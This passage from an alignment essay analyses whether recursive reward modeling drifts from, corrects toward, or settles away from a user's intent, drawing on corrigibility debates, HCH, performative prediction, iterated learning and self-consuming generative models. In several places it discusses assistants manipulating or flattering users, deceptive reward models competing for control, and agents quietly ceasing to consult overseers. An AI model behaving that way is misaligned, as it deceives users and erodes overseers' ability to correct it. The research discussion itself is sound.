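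*u* is likely to be largest on the hard tasks that the user needed an assistant for. Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, remarks that a preschooler couldn't vet his plans even if he sincerely wanted the child to fix his mistakes. McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility Scales to Value Alignment*, quotes the remark but disagrees with Harms's conclusion. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers a plan whose central concept its supervisor has never heard of. The supervisor's unassisted verdict on that plan might be a guess, which would do little harm on average. But it might favor plans that use familiar terms, and that bias would recur at every level.

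The weighting also relies on both kinds of judgment covering the same work. If the user judges short stories alone and novels with an assistant, the reward model can learn one standard for stories and another for novels. The gain on novels would then stay at 1.2 however many stories the user read. So the user has to read some novels in full, which the recursion was meant to avoid. A developer could collect a few such judgments and weight them heavily. The reward model would then depend a lot on the user's mood on those few occasions, but that error is at least mostly random.

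Earlier assistants can still influence a user who now judges without one. Someone who has relied on tidy summaries for a year may prefer tidy plots even when reading alone. McCluskey mentions a related risk, that the person in charge gets into the habit of endorsing whatever the AI proposes. He isn't sure how to analyze this risk, but thinks it is easier to avoid than the biggest ones. One precaution would be to get unassisted judgments from people who have never used the assistants. This works if their considered views resemble the original user's, which is more likely when they are checking for factual errors than when they are judging fiction by taste.

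### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

The most influential argument for self-correction concerns what the assistants are trying to do. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its overseer find out whether they built the right AI, fix any mistakes, stay informed about its behavior and remain in control. This covers more than allowing itself to be switched off. For example, a corrigible assistant would tell the user that their ratings seem to favor tidy plots and suggest they read an ambiguous novel in full.

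Christiano observes that an agent generally prefers to build agents that share its preferences, so an agent that has inherited a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on, and the next agent may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. It therefore tries to reduce its error without knowing exactly what the error is.

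From this Christiano concludes that corrigible agents lie in a broad basin of attraction. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, where it means the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley drains into the same river. The first agent needs to be close enough to be corrigible, but it needn't share the user's values exactly. Christiano contrasts walking along a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide the walker back. (*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values have such a basin too, which is a separate question.)

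Christiano argues that corrigibility should be easier to get right than the user's taste in novels, because an agent doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a proposed plan misleads someone than to invent the deception. He expects agents to get better at predicting such preferences as they become more capable.

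The argument is about what Christiano calls an act-based agent, which tries to satisfy the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct the agent. It doesn't cover an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it shares with the overseer. Christiano warns that a slight divergence in those goals would turn such an agent into the overseer's adversary.

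### What the induction then has to preserve

This changes the proof by induction. Christiano asks only that a corrigible agent *k* − 1 help produce a corrigible agent *k*, not that every agent's standard stay within a fixed tolerance of the user's reflective intent. The agents' standards may drift, but the agents keep trying to correct the drift as long as it isn't large enough to destroy corrigibility. Christiano wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along, rather than for "benignity", his term for optimizing in accordance with our preferences.

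He also says that the basin lets developers treat failures as discrete events rather than worry about every slight perturbation. That improves the odds, but the risk still accumulates. If each level has an independent 1% chance of producing an agent that isn't corrigible, all ten levels in a ten-level process succeed about 90% of the time. At 5% per level, that falls to about 60%. Reliability amplification would reduce the chance of a bad agent at each level, so it suits discrete failures better than it suits drift.

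The new invariant is also weaker than the old one, because a corrigible agent may still do harm. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows that an agent can be corrigible without being a net benefit to humans, and vice versa. This is consistent with Christiano's view, since he claimed only that corrigibility leads to aligned behavior over time. But his claim also requires the overseer to notice what the agent reports and respond sensibly. McCluskey likewise says that the benefits of corrigibility depend on how reasonable the person in charge is.

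Recursive reward modeling also differs from the case Christiano argues about, in which agents build their successors. Here the assistant only advises the user, and the next agent learns from the user's verdicts. A corrigible assistant that helps judge novels doesn't make the agent that writes them corrigible unless the user rewards corrigible behavior as well as good novels. The writing agent might never need to accept a correction until it becomes an evaluation assistant itself.

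The reward may even favor the wrong behavior. Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two ways to use human approval. An agent that maximizes the approval it will eventually receive has a reason to manipulate the person who gives it. Scoring the agent's plans by the person's present judgment removes that reason, because people who aren't yet brainwashed generally dislike plans to brainwash them. Recursive reward modeling scores what the agent has done, after it has had a chance to influence the user. If users reward sycophancy, training will reinforce the error instead of correcting it, at least until they notice.

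Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a formal version of the inductive property. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive an update from the developers. The goal is recursively corrigible if any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. To construct such a goal, Hudson imagines that the agent can reject updates without giving anything up, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking them. The new goal rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had rejected the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent then chooses the same actions as before but accepts the update.

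Hudson tested the construction in two gridworlds, which are very simple simulated environments, and found that agents could learn the goals and behaved as intended. But the construction addresses only resistance to correction, so keeping the human informed has to come from the original goal. Christiano's basin depends most on this second part of corrigibility, because an assistant that accepts every correction but suggests none leaves the inherited distortion in place until the user finds it.

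Christiano himself stated the main limitation, which is that if agents have to learn corrigible reasoning, it can fail in unfamiliar situations like anything else they learn. Learned corrigibility, he wrote, "is not itself an adequate protection" against such failures. He set aside whether the agent's learned predictions would remain reliable outside its training distribution, and suggested adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make the agent fail and train it on them. He also accepted that some small changes to an agent would throw it out of the basin, so developers have to design agents whose likely successors stay inside. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses only the hope that agents trained to be corrigible will remain so in novel situations.

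### Whether the corrections run out

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the process would remove the visible faults and then "run out of fuel". He compares it to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but that you can test only on a lake. The first tests reveal leaks and drag, which are easy to fix. After that the ship passes every test, and you learn nothing from further testing about rusted bolts in a storm. You need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks AI researchers lack an equivalent theory for AI. In his analogy, the storm stands for an AI that has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

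One of Gillen's examples fits the recursion closely. An agent might seek the approval of an imagined overseer but consult that overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. While the agent is weak, it appears thoroughly corrigible. As it becomes more capable, it consults the overseer less often and eventually stops. This could happen without any level making a mistake that its tests could detect. Gillen adds that the easiest way to fix bad behavior in machine learning is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or merely teach the agent to pass the test.

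In terms of the linear model, he is saying that visible and hidden distortion have different gains. Suppose each level adds 0.01 of each, and correction halves the visible distortion a level inherits but leaves the hidden distortion unchanged. After ten levels, visible distortion has levelled off at about 0.02 and hidden distortion has reached 0.10. The developers' tests measure only the visible distortion, so the recursion appears to correct itself.

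A corrigible assistant could report problems that the tests miss, but Gillen doubts this would help much. The AI, like the researchers, has to guess how it will behave after the most important changes in circumstances. He accepts that better tools and more patches improve the odds somewhat. Still, after listing flaws that could pass every available test for several models of intelligence, he concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He acknowledges that this exercise could exaggerate the risk, since it rewards creativity in inventing flaws. His estimate of the risk is a gut-level judgment, though he thinks comparisons with shipbuilding and with how machine-learning systems have generalized so far can help calibrate it.

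A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which an AI runs into a problem and reports it before the problem has changed its motives. Gillen replied that such changes are often abrupt, since people who realize they don't endorse a habit usually do so all at once. But he granted that the agent with the imagined overseer might change gradually enough to raise an alarm. The commenter pointed out that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and usually leave a religion in stages. Gillen called the religious comparison decent and said he wasn't claiming a strict dilemma, only that the paths from one state to the other are varied and hard to catch. If each agent in the recursion is only slightly more capable than the last, as it can be, a gradual change gives several successive assistants a chance to notice it, but an abrupt one may fall entirely within a single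 level.

Another commenter thought that Gillen had the trend backwards. As AI systems become more capable, they can do more of the correcting themselves, so the process needn't stop at the limit of human ability. For it to converge, the humans and the AI together have to make progress on average. Gillen agreed that some nearly aligned agents would correct themselves, but said that the important flaws are those an agent would keep after reflecting on them. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes the user likes tidy plots can discover its mistake, but one that has come to value tidy plots for their own sake has no mistake to discover. The basin argument applies well to the first assistant, but it applies to the second only if a stronger wish to be corrected overrides the preference.

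McCluskey replies that Gillen's argument shows that alignment is hard in general, not that corrigibility is worse than the alternatives. He argues that if full corrigibility proves very hard, people working with an AI slightly better than humans should see the danger more clearly than anyone can now, and could arrange an international agreement to slow down. In the meantime, they should keep the AI away from unusual situations. McCluskey also thinks the preschooler comparison is misleading because we picture an adult with their own goals. He compares a corrigible AI to an honest mechanic, whose advice a customer can safely follow without understanding the reasoning.

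A commenter on McCluskey's post objected that the best available option may still be unlikely to succeed. The objection is right about target drift, because the gain could exceed one under corrigibility and under every rival. The argument still needs evidence that users can check the result for themselves. The customer can trust the mechanic because the car later runs well or badly, but a user who relies on successive assistants to say whether the novels are good may have no comparable test.

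Byrnes rejects iterated amplification, which he thinks could never produce very powerful AI, but keeps the idea of agents guided by approval. He compares this to how people behave: someone who admires an honest friend won't trick the friend into thinking them honest, because they imagine the friend would be appalled by the plan, even if the real friend would never find out. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good, since there seemed to be no feedback loop to do it. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning such an AI and was still looking for one.

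## The case that it settles on a different target

The distortion could stop growing without going away. In the linear model, this happens when the gain is below one, and the distortion settles at *b*/(1 − λ). That model makes a strong assumption about how users react to assistants. Three other lines of theory reach similar conclusions by studying models that learn from data that earlier models influenced. These theories were developed for other subjects, such as credit scoring and the evolution of language, so the premises of each result may not hold when a person supplies new judgments at every level.

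### What can stay fixed

The agents in the 2018 procedure can't reach a fixed point, because their jobs differ. Only the user's standard for judging a given piece of work can stay the same from one level to the next.

If a user ignores the assistant completely, the next standard is always the user's own unaided standard, whatever the previous one was, so the unaided standard is the only fixed point. If a user adopts every verdict the assistant suggests, then *T*(*J*) = *J* for every *J*, so any standard is a fixed point, however bad. Real users fall somewhere in between. A developer who finds that help from A₉ and help from A₁₀ lead to the same verdicts knows that the standard has stopped changing, but the reason may be that the user no longer contributes any judgment of their own.

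Leike and colleagues also allowed for training the agents jointly, possibly as copies of one agent. In the simplest version, a single model does the tasks and also helps the user evaluate the results, so there are no separate levels. After each batch of judgments, the developers update the model, and the updated model helps with the next batch. A fixed point here can be a whole model that another update would leave unchanged.

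Under joint training, an update that makes the model a better novelist could make it a worse judge of novels, and the worse judge would then help produce the next update. One remedy is to spend, say, half of the training on the tasks that people care about and half on the subtasks that come up during evaluation, such as checking a summary. But the subtasks keep changing as the model changes, and the remedy works only if doing both jobs isn't much harder for the model than doing one. Training on a weighted mix can also end with a model that judges worse than before, if its writing has improved enough to compensate. The user rates the evaluation subtasks with the same model's help, so the ratings might not reveal the decline.

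### Hubinger's tree

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks what the process would converge to if every round of training worked perfectly. He starts with amplification by imitation. Let Amp(*M*) be a person who answers a question with access to a model *M*. Repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*) leads to a fixed point of Amp, a system that gives the same answers as a person who can consult it. Christiano calls this system HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a huge tree of people in which one person answers the question and can put sub-questions to others, who can do the same in turn. Training would reach HCH exactly only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

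HCH is attractive because it contains only people. Hubinger hopes this makes it possible to ensure that all the optimization comes from them, since the developers can control what those people do. He accepts that the people might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but that problem concerns the people and their instructions.

Recursive reward modeling leads to a different tree. Hubinger treats all the agents as one model at different times and unrolls its training history. The newest model is at the top and maximizes a reward learned from a person who consulted an earlier model. That earlier model maximized a reward learned from a person who consulted a still earlier one, and people and models keep alternating this way all the way down the tree.

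Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether this tree is aligned. Predicting its behavior would require knowing what a model becomes when reward modeling runs to its limit, and nobody knows this exactly even for a single round. The answer depends, among other things, on whether the agent can trick the user into thinking it is doing well and whether the reward model develops goals of its own. The tree contains many such models, each trained on a different subtree, and some might be deceptive. If the models also care about the final output, they could compete for control of the tree.

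The models are also the reason to want this tree, because they can find ideas that no person would have had, whereas HCH can't go beyond what people can work out together. For a related method that trains the model on a person's approval, Hubinger describes a way to get HCH back, in which the person scores each answer by how far it is from what they would have done before seeing it. A similar rule for novels would require the user to work out, with help, what novel they would have written, which is the work that rewarding the agent for results was meant to avoid.

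Hubinger's tree has a person between every two models, so it includes new human judgments. But it doesn't specify how much each person's verdict depends on the model below. Without that, we can't tell from the tree whether successive standards settle, or how far from the user's reflective intent they would be if they did.

### Models that change their own training data

The theory of performative prediction does include a measure of this dependence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant may default on a loan, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on the resulting data, those data support the original prediction.

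Let θ stand for the model and *D*(θ) for the data that result from using it. The bank retrains by picking the model that best fits *D*(θ), the new model produces new data, and the bank retrains again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. In recursive reward modeling, the data would be the judgments that users make with the current model's help.

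Suppose θ measures how tidy a plot the model favors, and the user's reflective intent is 1. When a model at θ helps the user judge, the user's judgments average 1 + 0.3θ, and each retrained model matches that average. Starting from θ = 0, successive retrainings give 1, 1.3, 1.39 and 1.417, approaching 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. The first retrained model matches the user's intent, because the model at 0 had no influence on the judgments. Every later retraining moves the model further from that intent, although each one fits its data perfectly. At 1.43, retraining changes nothing, so the developers see a model that agrees with its users and seems to need no correction.

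The example converges because the judgments move by only 0.3 when the model moves by 1. If they moved by 1.2, retraining would give 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on without limit. Perdomo and colleagues' general condition is

*s* < γ/β.

Here *s* is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is the penalty for a bad fit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *s*β/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that *s* is below one.

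When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 if it predicts less, so each retraining flips the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives the same condition and says convergence is not guaranteed if any part of it fails.

Neural networks usually violate this condition, since their loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. That suits the recursion better, because users react to an assistant's reports, not its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well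 as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. A developer could do the same by keeping the judgments that users made with earlier assistants. Those judgments can help the process settle, but in the tidy-plot example the stable point would still be 1.43.

A stable model also needn't be the best one by the theory's own measure, the model's loss on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the actual chance. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the squared error is lowest if the model predicts 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The higher prediction has a lower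 error because it makes heads more likely, which makes the coin easier to predict.

The gap can be much worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the point where this loss is highest. With γ = β = 1 and a sensitivity of 0.75, one can build a case in which each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks toward zero. The loss that the model actually incurs is −0.25θ², which is greatest at zero. Each retraining lowers the loss on the existing data, but the resulting shift in the data more than cancels the gain.

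Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie close to the best ones when the sensitivity is small compared with γ. This does not rule out target drift, because the best model in their sense has a low loss on the judgments it brings about, and an assistant can achieve that by making the user's judgments easier to predict. For example, a user who always agrees with the assistant is perfectly predictable. In the tidy-plot example, if the random variation in the judgments is the same for every model, the stable point and the best point coincide at 1.43, and both miss the user's reflective intent by 0.43.

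New human judgments at every level don't conflict with this theory, which already assumes fresh data in every round. The theory also assumes, more doubtfully, that *D* never changes. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model produce the same data whenever developers deploy it. A user who grows more trusting over the years, or who has learned to watch for tidy plots, will respond differently to the same assistant. Developers could test this by having the user judge some old novels again with the old assistant. The tasks also change between levels, and a user's reaction to a chapter summary may poorly predict their reaction to a report on a whole series. If *D* changes slowly, the judgments may follow a moving stable point, but if it changes quickly, the theory no longer predicts where they go.

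### Learners who learn from learners

The theory of iterated learning uses learners' biases to predict where a chain of learners will end up. Researchers developed it to explain why languages share features, since each generation learns to speak from people who had to learn the language themselves. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes a chain in which the first learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data for the second learner, who does the same for the third.

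Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that if all learners share the same prior, the chance that a learner far down the chain picks a given hypothesis tends to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data started the chain.

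Suppose hypothesis A is "the user wants tidy plots" and hypothesis B is "the user wants the ending that suits the story". B is true, but every learner starts with a 0.7 prior on A. Each sees one observation, which points to the correct hypothesis 80% of the time. If it points to A, the learner's belief in A rises to 0.90, and if it points to B, the belief falls to 0.37. The first learner's observation comes from the truth, so its average belief in A is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.48. Later learners see only what the previous learner produced, so the average belief in A rises to 0.63, then 0.68, and approaches the prior of 0.70. After three learners, the chain has nearly lost the evidence for B.

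Kalish (2007) reported an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions from one another's responses. It confirmed that such chains end up reflecting the learners' biases. The loss can also be quick when each learner gets a fixed amount of data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution with *n* possible hypotheses, in which the chain learns nothing new after a number of rounds that grows only about as fast as log *n* × log log *n*.

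In recursive reward modeling, the learners would be the successive reward models and agents, and the prior would be their bias toward whatever is easy for them to learn. "Tidy" may well be easier for a neural network to learn than "suits the story". If the theorem applied, the recursion would end with a standard that reflected what is easy for the models to learn more than what the user wanted.

The theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because it requires that each learner's data come only from the previous learner, and in the recursion the user judges again at every level. When learners also get fresh data, the prior still affects where they settle but no longer determines it alone. If each learner in the example sees one fresh observation from the truth in addition to the inherited one, the probability of A settles at 0.50 instead of 0.70. With five fresh observations, it settles at 0.12.

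Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, found a similar effect with a weaker kind of fresh information. Their learners also saw new things to talk about, but nobody told them the right words. Perfors and Navarro show that if these things are a representative sample of the world and learners expect some things to be more common than others, the chain converges to a mixture of the learners' prior and the structure of the world. They then ran chains of 20 people who learned made-up names for 36 squares that varied in size and brightness, with nobody correcting the names. People at the end of the chain had names for large and small squares when the sizes fell into two clear groups, and for dark and light squares when the brightness levels did. The final languages scored about 0.7 for the expected grouping and about 0.07 for the other, on a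 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. There were only two chains per condition, but the difference is large.

These results are encouraging only to the extent that the new judgments add new information. A judgment made with an assistant's help partly repeats what the assistant already believed. If the learner counts five such judgments as five independent observations, it gives the inherited belief too much weight. In the extreme case, where the user merely confirms what the assistant reports, all the data come from the previous learner, as Griffiths and Kalish assume, and the chain returns to the prior. The recursion gets closer to this case as the assistants' influence grows.

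Their result also depends on how learners choose. If each learner takes the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, a learner with a 0.7 prior on A believes whichever hypothesis its one observation supports. Far down the chain, A and B are then equally likely, so the prior has no effect. A 0.9 prior, however, is too strong for one observation to outweigh, so every learner believes A. A small change in a bias can therefore have no effect on the outcome or determine it completely. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) offers a method for telling whether a language model's decisions are random or deterministic, which researchers need to know when they use such chains to measure a model's prior.

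Another premise is that all learners use the same learning procedure, but each agent in the recursion may be larger than the last and have a different job. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) adds that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. If so, a chain of them may gradually lose the information in the original data without settling on anything like a prior. Iterated learning is therefore more useful for predicting which way the agents' biases will shift the target than for predicting where it will settle.

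### Retraining on what people chose

In recursive reward modeling, the user judges an agent's work, so the agent determines the options. A growing number of papers study models that retrain on their own output after people have picked what they like. Users of image generators already supply such data. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for a prompt, and the user chooses one to enlarge. A public dataset has collected these enlarged pictures.

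Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze this loop. In each round the model produces *K* candidates. The user picks one, with a probability that rises with the candidate's reward, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. If each new model trains only on these picks, the average reward rises until the model produces only the highest-reward samples the first model could produce.

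A mild preference is enough to make the process settle on a different target. Suppose that half of a model's novels have tidy plots, and that a user picks a tidy novel over an ambiguous one 55% of the time. If *p* is the share of tidy novels, the next model's share is *p* + 0.1*p*(1 − *p*). The share reaches about 73% after ten rounds and more than 95% after thirty.

Ferbach and colleagues show that when *K* is very large, *t* rounds of this process have the same effect as one round of ordinary training on human feedback with a penalty of 1/*t* for departing from the original model. Such training normally includes this penalty so that the reward alone doesn't determine the model's behavior. Repeated retraining gradually removes that protection, even if each round changes the model only a little.

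They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, with an image classifier in place of the user. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward didn't specify a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output moved steadily apart. An evaluation assistant that can assess tidy novels more easily could favor them in the same way.

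In this model, the user makes fresh choices in every round, but the output still narrows because the user can only choose from what the agent offers. A user who would have loved an ambiguous novel can't pick one after the agent has stopped writing them. Ferbach and colleagues keep the reward function fixed, so this narrowing isn't target drift. The user applies one standard throughout, and the agent ends up with an exaggerated version of it. Drift would begin if the agent were then used to assist evaluation and led the user to expect tidy plots.

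Developers can limit the exaggeration by mixing reference data, which are samples from outside the loop such as novels that people wrote, into every round. If 10% of the training data come from a reference set in which half the novels are tidy, the share of tidy novels in the example settles at 69%. With 60% reference data, it settles just below 52%. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment with the classifier's confidence as the reward, training on two-thirds real data kept the class shares roughly even, while the average reward still rose somewhat.

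*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to users who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. If users choose among *K* candidates and reference data make up more than 1 − 1/*K* of the total, the process converges to a single fixed point. The threshold is half the data for two candidates and three quarters for four. Without reference data, the process still converges, but a tiny change in the reward can change the outcome completely. For example, an even mix of tidy and ambiguous novels stays even if both earn exactly the same reward, but the tidy ones eventually take over if they earn even slightly more.

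A little reference data may not be enough when something systematically distorts the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real images with images selected by simulated malicious users, and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. Evaluation assistants can have a similar effect without being malicious if they bias many choices in the same direction.

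Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption of a fixed reward, which brings the theory much closer to target drift. After each round, the user's preferences shift partway toward the features of the model's current output. Without reference data, the process can end in many different places, depending on where it starts. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the process has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. That equilibrium includes both the model's output and the user's preferences, so both may end up different from where they started.

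The proof requires a very large share of reference data. For users with preferences as strong as those simulated in the main experiments, its condition allows about one user-chosen sample in ten billion. Even for users with almost no preferences, it allows at most one in six. Wei and colleagues note that their constants are worst-case values, and in practice much less reference data seems to suffice. With 90% real images, models whose simulated users started out preferring airplanes or cats both kept producing roughly equal shares of all ten classes for 20 rounds. This is unsurprising, because nine in ten training images came from an even mix. The preferences also moved only 1% of the way in each round, so after 20 rounds, 82% of the weight was still on the initial preference. These runs are therefore weak evidence of where the user's standard would settle.

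The recursion has no exact counterpart to reference data. Human-written novels could keep the agent's output varied, but they wouldn't stop an assistant from changing how the user judges novels. The closest thing to reference data for the user's standard is a set of judgments the user makes without help, but those are least reliable on the tasks that call for an assistant.

Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the reference data to steer the equilibrium. In one test, they wanted each of four image classes, out of ten, to make up at least 8% of the output. When half the training data came from an even reference set, all four ended up below that, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A reference set that their algorithm designed kept all four between 8.4% and 11.3% while supplying only a third of the data. The method works if developers can list the qualities they want to preserve, but in the earlier example of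 the novelist that copied from existing books, nobody had thought to list originality.

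## The case that there is no stable target to reach

On some questions, the user's reflective intent may depend on who helps them reflect. Anyone who says that a recursion drifts, corrects itself or settles in the wrong place assumes that this intent is a stable target.

Suppose a user has never thought much about how novels should end. One assistant, in its reports, points out how the last chapter of a tidy novel shows why details in the first chapter mattered. After a year of such reports, the user loves tidy endings and can explain why. If a different assistant had pointed out the questions that an ambiguous novel leaves with its readers, the same user would have come to love ambiguous endings. Neither assistant reports anything false, and the user has time to think in both cases. If both tastes are reasonable results of reflection, neither departs from what the user really wanted, because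 nothing about the user determined beforehand which taste they should have, and so target drift on this question has no definite size.

This could be true even if the user reached a firm and lasting view every time, because such a view would not show that the recursion had found what the user wanted all along.

### Dai's exchange with Leike

Wei Dai worried that human judgment may fail in unfamiliar situations. Leike put this worry outside the paper's scope because, as he wrote under Vika's 2018 announcement, the paper deals with aligning a single agent to a single user, which he thought was the hardest technical part of the problem.

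Dai didn't think this was a natural division, because the trouble with human judgment already arises with one agent and one user. He wrote that it is hard even to define what aligning an agent to that user means without some account of how the user's judgment fails and what to do about it. He asked readers to imagine that the user is itself an AI that has learned only a partial utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome). The function gives reasonable values in a narrow region and a mix of "I don't know" and random extrapolation outside it. A second agent tries to help by searching for the outcome with the highest value, and the search ends up outside the region. On a naive definition, the second agent is aligned with the user because it maximized the user's utility function. Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable.

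"I don't know" is the safer of the two kinds of output, because the user can abstain. Recursion makes abstaining harder. A reward model has to score whatever the agent produces, so if the user abstains on some novels, the model extrapolates from the ones the user did judge. An assistant may also talk the user out of "I don't know" by giving reasons until one side seems stronger.

Leike and colleagues themselves start from the observation that a user has only an implicit understanding of the task's objective. A native speaker understands grammar implicitly too, yet can tell a good sentence from a bad one almost every time, so a reward model trained on the speaker's verdicts has something definite to learn. But an implicit understanding can also have gaps, as in the case Dai describes, and further questioning may then create an answer instead of revealing one.

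Dai also offered a more charitable version of Leike's position. Researchers don't yet know how to align an agent even to a user whose judgment they can assume is safe, and solving that easier problem might give them tools for the full one. He only wanted them to be clear about what would remain unsolved. One of the remaining problems, which Dai describes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, is how to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values. Machine-learning systems cope badly with inputs unlike their training data and with inputs chosen to fool them, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. But values can be corrupted only if they were sound to begin with. If the user had no view at all, the assistant supplies one, and it is less clear what would count as supplying the wrong one.

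### Whether human values have a basin of attraction

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai returned to the subject to answer Christiano's argument that corrigible agents lie in a broad basin of attraction. He treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as one agent, whose preferences may be a distorted version of the overseer's true ones. An overseer might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, or make an innocent mistake about which new experiences are safe. Distorted preferences about how to form preferences may be worse. Dai's examples include a lack of interest in arguments against one's moral beliefs, and many powerful people's preference for advisers who agree with them. In recursive reward modeling, an overseer with that preference would favor sycophantic assistants.

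Dai concluded that corrigibility is safe only if there is a second basin, around the overseer's true values, that draws the human and the AI together toward those values. He wasn't sure there is one. He also noted that such a basin might make other approaches safe too, including an AI that tries to learn human values directly. That would weaken the case for preferring corrigibility.

Abram Demski guessed that the basin exists if people are "appropriately careful", and that it is thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. He imagined a system that works out values roughly as people do, using its current best guess at what a mistake is to look for mistakes in its reasoning. If it starts close enough to our position, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. He thought that general principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular questions of value,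 and that good principles tend to correct themselves. But he wanted every successive system to aim at the same abstract target, which is what human values would be if we did more philosophy. Building each system from the current best guess would instead produce a random walk. Recursive reward modeling is closer to the random walk, unless the user keeps the abstract target in mind at every level. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and generously counted three people working full time on the relevant questions.

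Another commenter knew of no way to locate "true values" except as the values in the basin we reach by reflecting in the way we would most endorse. If there is no such basin, true values remain under-defined. On this view, an overseer whose reflection could end in several places has no hidden true values to find.

A third commenter asked whether a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to the people alive at the time could lead to several different stable outcomes. The commenter thought it would be astonishing if there were only one, since the AI helps build the society that forms the next generation of overseers. People living in a stable outcome don't object to it, because if they did they would correct it, so their approval can't show which outcome is best. To choose between paths, the commenter suggested taking the one on which humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That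 would rule out a future in which everyone lies around with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center, but it offers little help with questions unrelated to survival, such as how a novel should end.

The sharpest disagreement came from a commenter who thought Dai had misdescribed the chain. The commenter argued that every AI in a corrigible chain refers back to the same stable overseers, and that it would be strange if the overseers' slight instability led every successor to make the same mistake. The commenter allowed one exception, that the AIs might nudge the overseers toward different preferences along the way, but thought they would have to behave in very contrived ways to do so. In recursive reward modeling they wouldn't, since the assistants are there to change the user's verdicts. The commenter also argued that if people have deep preferences at odds with their shallow ones, the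 deep ones are facts about them that a capable AI could discover. That is a good answer for a user who is mistaken about what they want, but it doesn't show that people have a deep preference about everything.

### Why reflection can end in different places

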